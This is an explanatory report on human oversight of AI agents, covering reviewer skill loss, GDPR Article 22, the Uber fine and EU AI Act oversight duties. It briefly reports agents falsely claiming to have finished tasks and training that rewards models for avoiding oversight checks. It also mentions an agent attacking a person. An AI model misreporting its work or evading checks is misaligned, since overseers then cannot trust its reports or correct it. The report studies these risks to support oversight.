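They argue first that people learn to spot mistakes by doing the work themselves. A caseworker who calculates entitlements every day knows what an unusual case looks like. If an agent does the calculations, she gets fewer chances to look for evidence and consider other explanations, and a new colleague may never learn to do so. Both will then find it harder to recognise the agent's mistakes. Because the agent is usually right, both will also need to intervene less often, and their attention will drift.

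Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make problems even harder for supervisors to notice.

The evidence for lasting erosion is indirect. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on other people's research and contains no experiment. It cites studies of skill loss under automation, developers' complaints that supervising agents is dull, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from checking an agent. The paper is also not independent of the one by Dhanorkar and colleagues, because it relies on their interviews in several places and Passi is an author of both.

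The tester experiment shows a decline within one session, which a night's sleep might reverse. To test the larger claim, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months, plant errors in the work they check, and compare their hit and false alarm rates with those of people who still do the task by hand. None of the studies discussed here did this. The feedback loop is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is also untested.

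One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often within a long plan, that the user must authorise. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't establish that people get worse at supervising them with experience. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could even mean they had learned when to step in, although the data don't show whether they interrupted the right runs.

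### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to slow or reverse the decline, including better interfaces, training, rotation between tasks, and having people approve fewer, more important decisions. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

Researchers have tested interfaces the most. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. One varied what participants learned before the task, and the other varied how the information appeared during it. Both changes significantly affected how well participants detected errors, so this ability is not fixed. The tasks were short, however, and supervisors may respond differently after months of the same work.

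The three-month study of university tutors by Faas and colleagues is closer to everyday conditions. The tutors found reviewing the assistant's conversations repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter for choosing which conversations to examine made the work more interesting, and a way to share findings gave the tutors a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, and no interface could have solved this, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study had eight tutors, too few for statistical tests, and it examined how they experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught.

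More information may also make oversight worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that a longer record of an agent's steps makes an overseer more likely to reject work, and so to halt more correct work, even if the overseer's sensitivity does not fall. The overseers in the paper are language models, so it is at most a reason to run the same test on people. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, human overseers saw a breakdown of every grade and still followed the discriminatory models as often as the fair ones.

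Training, rotation and breaks make sense in principle, but there is little direct evidence that they help people who work with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. A benefits reviewer, for example, might calculate some claims herself each week. They also propose that staff record their own view of a case before seeing the agent's. This would make it harder for the agent's answer to influence them, but it would take nearly as long as deciding the case without an agent. Enforced breaks are meant to counter the fall in refusal rate seen in the tester study, but that study did not test whether the rate recovered after a break. Mitchell and colleagues call for researchers to evaluate these measures.

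Another of their proposals is for an organisation to test its own reviewers by planting known errors, which they call canaries, among the actions awaiting review. Suppose the benefits office adds ten invented wrongful suspensions to each week's cases. If a reviewer catches eight in a week in March but only four in a week in June, the office can offer her a break or check whether her workload has grown. It should also count how many correct actions she stops, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. These tests would supply the kind of evidence that Green and Walter asked for. But they are also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases rather than real mistakes.

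One argument for requiring fewer approvals is that a reviewer with 100 suspensions to check has far more time for each than one with 2,000 checks to approve. Anthropic's data offer some support. Users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Users evidently think about plans, but they may reject them mostly because they prefer a different approach, and the data do not show how many harmful plans they approved.

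Fewer approvals could also bring back the problem Bainbridge described. Someone who reviews three difficult suspensions a week has time to study each one, but gets much less practice than a caseworker who decides thirty. An office that reduces approvals would therefore have to give reviewers other casework to keep their knowledge current, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

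## The law on decisions taken without a human

European law treats a decision very differently depending on whether a person took a meaningful part in it, even though people often supervise software badly. The main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority relied on it to fine Uber almost €825 million. The article suits software that produces one score or applies one rule, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may take a dozen steps in one run with no obvious decision among them.

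### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by stopping a benefit or cancelling a contract. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can have similarly significant effects. The AEPD looks for decisions that could considerably affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or in extreme cases lead to exclusion or discrimination. The article's wording does not require harm, so an agent that grants a benefit also takes a decision with legal effects.

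An organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all relevant information.

An organisation may automate a decision under three exceptions: if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company whose staff could reasonably make the decision will struggle to show that automating it is necessary. Consent must be freely given, which rules it out for most benefit claimants, who would lose their income by refusing.

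The hypothetical benefits office would therefore need a law that authorises automated suspensions. Germany, for instance, lets authorities issue fully automated decisions if legislation permits it and an official would have no discretion. An instruction to suspend payments when income has "changed significantly" calls for judgement, so the office's agent probably could not make that decision alone under German law.

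Organisations that rely on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In every case, the organisation must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences.

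Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. An agent can break this rule by accident. The ICO warns that agents may infer sensitive information and use it in a decision even when their task does not involve such information. If a claimant uploads a hospital letter to explain a gap in her earnings, the benefits agent may take her diagnosis into account, even though no one at the office asked it to.

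### How the Court of Justice widened "decision"

Two judgments about credit checks largely determine how the article applies when several organisations or programs contribute to a result.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

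In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the agency had produced the score.

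*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that she had a right to be told, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data the software had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

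For the benefits agent, a useful explanation might be that the payment would have continued if the payroll search had not returned a €3,000 salary from a particular employer. A claimant who has never worked there would see the mistake at once. To give this explanation, the office must know which record the agent relied on in her case, and it cannot safely rely on the agent's own explanation afterwards.

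### The Uber decision

Uber's drivers earn money only while their app accounts are active, and Uber's software could deactivate those accounts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the resulting case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The case began when 171 drivers in France complained to the French authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not properly informed them of this. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, although some news reports say it began in 2020.

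Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings. Suspected fraud, such as taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, led to a temporary deactivation. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and to a permanent one if they stayed low.

Uber had a better practical reason to automate fraud suspensions than to automate decisions based on low ratings. A driver who inflates fares may cheat several more passengers before an employee opens the file. Ratings usually fall over many trips, so an employee would have had time to read the comments and ask the driver about them. The Dutch authority nevertheless found both practices unlawful, so even a temporary suspension can be a significant decision if it stops someone's income.

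Accounts of the authority's reasoning on human involvement differ slightly. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, which cooperated in the investigation, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a lawyers' commentary, reports that Uber was able to have staff review these decisions, but that this review did not meet the requirement to be effective and capable of changing the outcome. Both accounts could be true if drivers could reach an employee only after losing access.

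Uber disputes much of this. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports the weaker claim that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently in this way. Only the first version contradicts the authority's finding about the past. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber also says that it abandoned the practices in 2021 for fraud suspensions and in 2022 for deactivations based on ratings.

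Uber also objects that the fine is disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, who were probably a larger group. The Dutch authority has not published a total.

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts at about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending drivers' data to the United States.

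Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that the courts had not yet made a final decision. They may reduce or annul the fine. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled in court or were being challenged by companies. A Swiss digital-rights group is also preparing a compensation claim on behalf of drivers.

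IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects the appeal to help define the boundary between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in effect the decision. It may not, because if the judges agree that nobody took part, they will not need to decide how much participation would have been enough. A 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is more helpful on that point. The court ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had examined those cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

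### Applying the test to an agent's run

The claimant in the earlier example lost her benefit because the agent confused her with a namesake. The suspension is the easiest step to call a decision, because it changes what the office pays her. But a lawyer who examined only that step would miss the mistake in the payroll search.

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include an earlier calculation on which the outcome heavily depends. On that reading, a court could treat everything from the payroll search to the suspension as one automated decision, because the office controls the whole run. The claimant could then demand an explanation of the search as well.

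The judgment could matter more if another company carried out the search. Suppose the office buys an identity-matching service that reports "same person, 97% likely", and the agent always acts on results above 95%. By analogy with the credit agency, the matching company might then be making automated decisions itself, even though it knows nothing about the benefit. The analogy is not exact, because *SCHUFA* concerned a contract and a score about the person's future behaviour. The Court of Justice has not yet applied *SCHUFA* to a chain of AI agents.

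The timing of human involvement matters as much as its quality. If a caseworker examines the file before the suspension takes effect and can reject it, the decision is not solely automated. If she examines it the next morning, after the bank has skipped the payment, the software made the decision and she is reviewing it. Her review may satisfy the duty to offer human intervention, but the decision was still solely automated. The Uber case supports this reading, since the Dutch authority objected to temporary fraud suspensions even though Uber said staff reviewed cases before any permanent deactivation.

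Checking only a sample of decisions has a similar limit. If the agent suspends 100 payments a night and a caseworker checks ten of them before they take effect, the other 90 claimants have still received solely automated decisions, because the article protects each person against a decision about her. Sampling is valuable, though, since it may reveal a fault that affects them too.

Decisions that a human can cancel before they take effect are harder to classify. Suppose a caseworker has an hour to stop each suspension before it goes ahead. If she reviews a file and lets the suspension proceed, she has arguably taken part in the decision. If she is away, nobody has considered the case, and it would be odd for the claimant's rights to depend on a cancel option that nobody was there to use. The office would need to show that someone had examined the claimant's file. Requiring a person to approve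 each suspension gives better evidence of this, provided that the approver has time to read the file.

Setting limits in advance does not count as human involvement either. A manager who approves the rule "suspend if entitlement is zero" has decided on a policy without considering any particular claimant. People write the rules for every automated system, so if this were enough, Article 22 would never apply.

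Many of the harms that agents cause involve no decision about a person. When the benefits agent sends a letter to an old address, it discloses personal data without deciding anything about the claimant's rights. It also makes no decision about anyone when it reads the payroll records of 2,000 households and finds nothing. Other parts of the GDPR still apply, including the duties to keep data accurate and secure and to use no more of it than necessary. But the claimant has no right under Article 22 to a human review of the letter.

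An AI agent handling a benefits claim might keep asking for another payslip without ever refusing the claim. No single request has a significant effect, but after two months without money the result is much the same as a refusal. A court could treat the repeated requests together as a decision, since the Court of Justice has accepted that "decision" can cover a number of acts. To challenge it, the claimant would first have to realise that software was sending the requests.

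### How data protection authorities have answered

The Spanish guidance addresses these questions most directly. The AEPD states that an agent may automate a task without making an automated decision under Article 22. Its example is an agent that follows events on the internet and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests. If an agent does make such decisions, the organisation must establish which exception applies, provide the safeguards and check the restrictions on sensitive data and children. The AEPD also regards an agent's autonomy as a matter of design, since the organisation chooses which actions the agent may take unsupervised. It asks organisations to address harmful actions outside Article 22 through general risk management, including ways to reverse them.

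In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) stresses that an organisation stays responsible for what its AI agent does with personal data, even if it blames the agent for mistakes. The ICO says organisations should consider how a decision affects people, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest the decision and how a human can intervene meaningfully. It recognises that human intervention may become harder because agents make more decisions on the way to a goal, which leaves fewer opportunities to correct them, and may exchange messages that no human sees. It has promised to set out more detailed expectations in a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

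The French authority's notice on Uber concerns fixed rules, but its reasoning would also apply to agents. The notice relies on the absence of a human from the decision and on the drivers' loss of income, neither of which depends on the kind of software. An agent that studied a driver's whole history before closing her account might decide more accurately than a rating threshold, but it would still make the decision without a human.

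The hardest questions are which step in a run counts as the decision and how to treat a sampled review. Neither the AEPD's discussion of Article 22 nor the ICO's discussion of automated decisions answers them. The Dutch authority has come closer on the quality of review. According to PPC Land, the authority's draft, opened for comment in March 2025, would require reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when the case calls for it. The second condition is demanding, because an organisation would need some evidence that its reviewers do overrule mistakes. The hit and false alarm rates from planted errors could provide this evidence.

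### Looser and stricter rules

Other legislators have moved in both directions. The table compares the main rules for decisions with serious effects.

| Rule | When software may decide alone | What the affected person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents | Human intervention and a chance to contest, or the safeguards in the authorising law |
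| EU proposal of November 2025 | The same three grounds, but the contract ground applies even if a human could decide | Much the same |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On most legal grounds for using personal data, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Never, if the decision restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account | Written reasons and a human review |
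| California's privacy regulations | After notice to the person | An explanation, and usually a chance to opt out or appeal to a human |

The UK made the largest change when its 2025 Act replaced a general prohibition on solely automated decisions with a general permission subject to safeguards. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that a company may now rely on its "legitimate interests" to justify such decisions, meaning a business reason that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The company must tell people about the automated decisions and let them contest the result before a human. The firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations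 about what counts as "meaningful".

Under the UK rules, the benefits office could rely on its ordinary public task to suspend payments automatically, without a law that specifically authorised this, as long as it offered the safeguards. The claimant might therefore lose her payment before seeing a caseworker.

The European Commission's more modest proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also settle the meaning of "necessary" in companies' favour by letting them rely on the contract exception even if their staff could make the decision. PPC Land still described the change as a proposal in August 2026, and the Dutch authority decided the Uber case under the existing text.

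PPC Land suggests that the new wording would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. This is true of the contract exception, since Uber could no longer lose the argument merely because its employees could review ratings. But Uber would still have had to inform drivers properly and give them a real chance to contest the decision, and the authority's second finding was that it had not informed them.

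The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law on people who work through apps, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and any other equally harmful decision. Neither a contract nor the worker's consent creates an exception. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who supervise the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the directive protects them against dismissal for doing so. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

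These rules would have covered both of Uber's practices, including the brief fraud suspensions. A platform that wanted to suspend a driver within minutes at 3 a.m. would have to employ someone to make that decision, or choose a milder measure, such as withholding a disputed fare until morning.

California's privacy regulations apply from January 2027 to automated decisions in fields such as lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. A decision falls outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, examines it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is one of the clearest legal definitions of human involvement, although a company may find it easier to document that a reviewer was trained than that she paid attention. A separate 2026 law targets dismissals decided by AI alone. The reach of such a ban,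 like that of Article 22, depends on how much a manager must do before the decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

### Whether to loosen the prohibition

Supporters of looser rules can point to the poor record of human reviewers, such as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who did not correct discriminatory advice. If the law requires a human reviewer who adds little, people wait longer for a decision that is no better, and the organisation can blame an employee for its software's mistakes. A ban on automated decisions that also covers favourable ones can delay help. An agent that approved straightforward benefit claims overnight would spare families weeks of waiting, and a wrong approval would usually harm them less than a wrong refusal, as long as they did not later have to repay a large sum.

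Human reviewers can still help. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when a human played some part. This is weak evidence of what the staff contributed, but it does not support removing them.

A looser rule also shifts work to the affected person. A prohibition requires the organisation to justify automation before it begins, while a rule that permits automation with safeguards relies on the person to notice the decision, learn that software made it, and contest it. Many people will not do this. According to PPC Land, survey results that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 showed that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. The Michigan claimants who never received proper notice could not have used such a right even if they had known about it.

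Mills & Reeve concludes from the Uber case that a human must be available to step in when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. This is sensible advice for a company, but it does little to protect someone who cannot wait. A driver who wins her appeal after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income. Public enforcement is even slower. The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026.

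The case for loosening the rules is therefore much stronger for decisions that help people, or that an organisation can fully reverse, than for decisions that take away income, housing or work. The UK's safeguards would protect people better if a harmful decision took effect only after those affected had time to contest it, as in the earlier example of suspensions delayed by three weeks. The Act does not generally require such a delay.

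The Platform Work Directive's list of decisions is also easier to apply to AI agents. A developer may not know which of an agent's 12 steps a court would call the decision, but can easily require human approval before any tool call that suspends an account. However, an agent could do similar damage in ways not listed, such as by leaving a courier's account open but offering her almost no deliveries. The directive's reference to equally harmful decisions may cover this, but the courier would first have to prove that the software caused the shortage of work.

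## AI laws that require human oversight and a rights assessment

A claimant can rely on Article 22 only if she can point to a decision, which is difficult when an agent has taken a dozen small steps. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an organisation's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. If an agent's purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the duties cover everything it does in a run, including the payroll search. But most of these duties do not apply until December 2027, and it is disputed whether they require anyone to watch an agent while it works.

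### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This list does not include actions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture what agents do on their own. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, however, the European Commission says the existing definitions are sufficient, so the rules for AI systems apply to agents too. The Commission probably has the better argument, because the words "such as" leave the list open and an agent acts by writing a tool call, which is an output that other software carries out.

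Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as certain medical devices, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

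The annex includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The invented benefits agent is therefore high-risk. So is an agent that filters job applications or decides whether to end a courier's contract. Screening tenants for a private landlord is not listed, although assessing their creditworthiness is. Writing software is not listed either, so the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh would not have been high-risk, and the list offers little protection against such harms, which are unrelated to an agent's purpose.

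The Act exempts some minor tasks within the listed areas. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. An agent that sorts uploaded payslips into folders could qualify. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour or finances. The benefits agent evaluates household income, so it would not qualify.

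Dividing the work among several agents would not keep a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, according to draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that if some agents supply data to a system that makes decisions, the Commission would classify them all as a single system. An agent that searches a payroll would then be high-risk along with the one that suspends a payment. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having an employee approve the results does not take a system out of the category.

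### A general-purpose agent put to a high-risk use

Many agents have no single purpose. A single product might summarise meetings, answer customers and rank job applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that, as a result, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by describing its agent's purpose differently.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it much harder for providers to avoid high-risk classification. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent screening CVs. DLA Piper (2026) says this in effect presumes that broadly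 marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers already mention recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A deployer can also create a high-risk system by changing what an agent is used for. Suppose a provider sells an office assistant and rules out decisions about benefits in all its documentation. A team leader at a benefits office connects the assistant to the payment system and writes a page of instructions telling it to check claims. Under Article 25, the office then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without anyone there realising it. The office has to manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system complies with the Act.

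An office would struggle to do this for software it did not build. The 2026 amendment to the Act therefore requires the original provider to cooperate, which Gardhouse and colleagues say includes supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But a provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to the provider, and it should discourage the office from using the assistant for benefits. If the office does so anyway, it will have the most demanding duties in the Act without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

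### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to adopt. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

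| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | Staff know that it can confuse people with the same name, and notice a sudden rise in suspensions |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Staff know that they may accept a wrong result too easily |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows that a payroll match was uncertain |
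| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | A caseworker can restore a payment herself |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | A supervisor can halt the night's checks without leaving claims half finished |

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. If a supervisor halts an agent that handles benefits claims after it has suspended a payment but before it has sent the letter explaining why, the household loses its money and gets no explanation. The provider would have to decide in advance whether a stopped agent should finish the current claim or restore the previous payment status. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that some agents have no safe state to return to, because they have already placed an order or completed a transaction.

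Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice despite a clear warning about it. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee. A provider could meet much of this requirement with a good manual and a well-designed screen, but a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, could cite the word "effectively" to ask for evidence that overseers catch errors.

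Overseers also need information that does not come from the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked deployed agents and found that some reported finishing a task when the records showed they had not. They also warn that training can reward a model for avoiding human or automated checks, so an instruction to accept oversight may not be enough. A supervisor at the benefits office should therefore see the payment status in the office's own database, not just the agent's summary.

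### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's general duties. The benefits office must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities. Other duties concern logs and serious incidents.

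The requirement for support could matter as much as the requirement for training. A reviewer with 14 seconds for each check may be competent and authorised to restore payments, but she has no realistic chance of finding an error. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so an authority would have to judge whether the office had given her enough support.

Under the AI Act, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. A deployer must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This covers more cases than the GDPR's duty to disclose solely automated decisions, because it applies even if a caseworker makes the final choice. The office would therefore have to tell claimants about its agent whether or not anyone approved the suspensions.

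### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance.

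A benefits office would need a rights assessment, and so would a bank that scores loan applicants. A private employer that uses an agent to reject job applicants would not, even though the agent is high-risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise this gap. It is hard to justify by the severity of the harm, since being refused a job can harm someone more than being refused a loan.

The assessment must describe:

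- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which categories of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority. If the deployer finds during use that any element of the assessment has changed or is out of date, it must update the assessment. It may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings.

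Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require the rights assessment to address whether the law permits the measure. The officials behind Robodebt could have described their process, its duration and the people affected without mentioning that income averaging was unlawful. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, which must examine necessity and proportionality. Article 27 allows a deployer to build on that assessment. But in both cases organisations assess their own plans, and the officials who left the legal risk out of the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet might have left it out of an assessment too.

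### Assessing a run whose steps nobody can list

A deployer can easily describe the process of a scoring model that always follows the same steps, but the benefits agent can change its plan from one claim to the next, so an assessment could not list every possible run.

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor, has developed a method for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) explains it to researchers on EU-funded projects. The note is aligned with the AI Act but is not official EU guidance. The assessor plans and scopes the assessment, identifies risks, and then analyses and manages them. The version that the Catalan data protection authority published in 2025 uses simple ratings for the analysis. Likelihood combines how probable a harm is with how many of the people concerned it could affect, and severity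 combines how grave the harm is with how much effort it would take to overcome. The assessor rates each right separately and does not add the results into one score, so a benefit such as faster payments for most claimants cannot cancel out a danger to one of them.

None of these ratings requires the office to predict the agent's plan. The office can start with what the agent is able to do to someone. Whatever order the benefits agent chooses, it can read records, write a case note, change a payment status and send a letter. One possible assessment would look like this:

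| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly suspends a payment | High, at about 29 a night | High, since later repayment does not undo missed rent | Human approval lowers the likelihood, and a three-week delay lowers the severity |
| A letter to an old address tells a violent former partner where a claimant now lives | Low | Very high, since nobody can undo it | Staff handle letters in protected cases |
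| Repeated requests for documents make a claimant give up | Unknown before testing | High | A caseworker takes over after the second request |
| The agent reads the payroll records of people whose income has not changed | Certain | Low for most people | Narrower searches |

The third harm comes from a sequence of requests, so a list of single actions would miss it. To find such patterns, the office could run the agent on old claims without letting it change anything, then examine what it would have done. If the agent later did something in real use that the assessment did not cover, the office would have a clear reason to update it.

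Nannini and colleagues propose connecting a general assessment to individual runs by arranging an agent's work in four levels: the field, the process, the type of decision and the single action. In the benefits example, these would be social security, the nightly income check, suspensions, and the suspension of one woman's payment. The risks already identified for suspensions would apply to the single action, and live information could then raise the level of oversight. If the payroll match were uncertain, for example, the software would send her case to a caseworker. This would make good use of an assessment that otherwise goes unused, but they acknowledge that no existing system for controlling agents while they run does everything their proposal requires.

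The method is less reliable when an agent delegates work. The international standard for AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, helps organisations identify affected people, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it has no procedure for agents that pass tasks to other agents. If the benefits agent consulted another company's identity-matching agent, the office's assessment might include its own claimants but miss a claimant's namesake whose records the second agent searched. Gardhouse and Oueslati object more broadly that periodic assessment does not suit a system whose way of deciding changes through use. Article 27's duty to update the assessment helps only if somebody notices the change.

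### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amendment is separate from the proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
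| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
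| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out which systems fall under each of the last two dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains the new bans.

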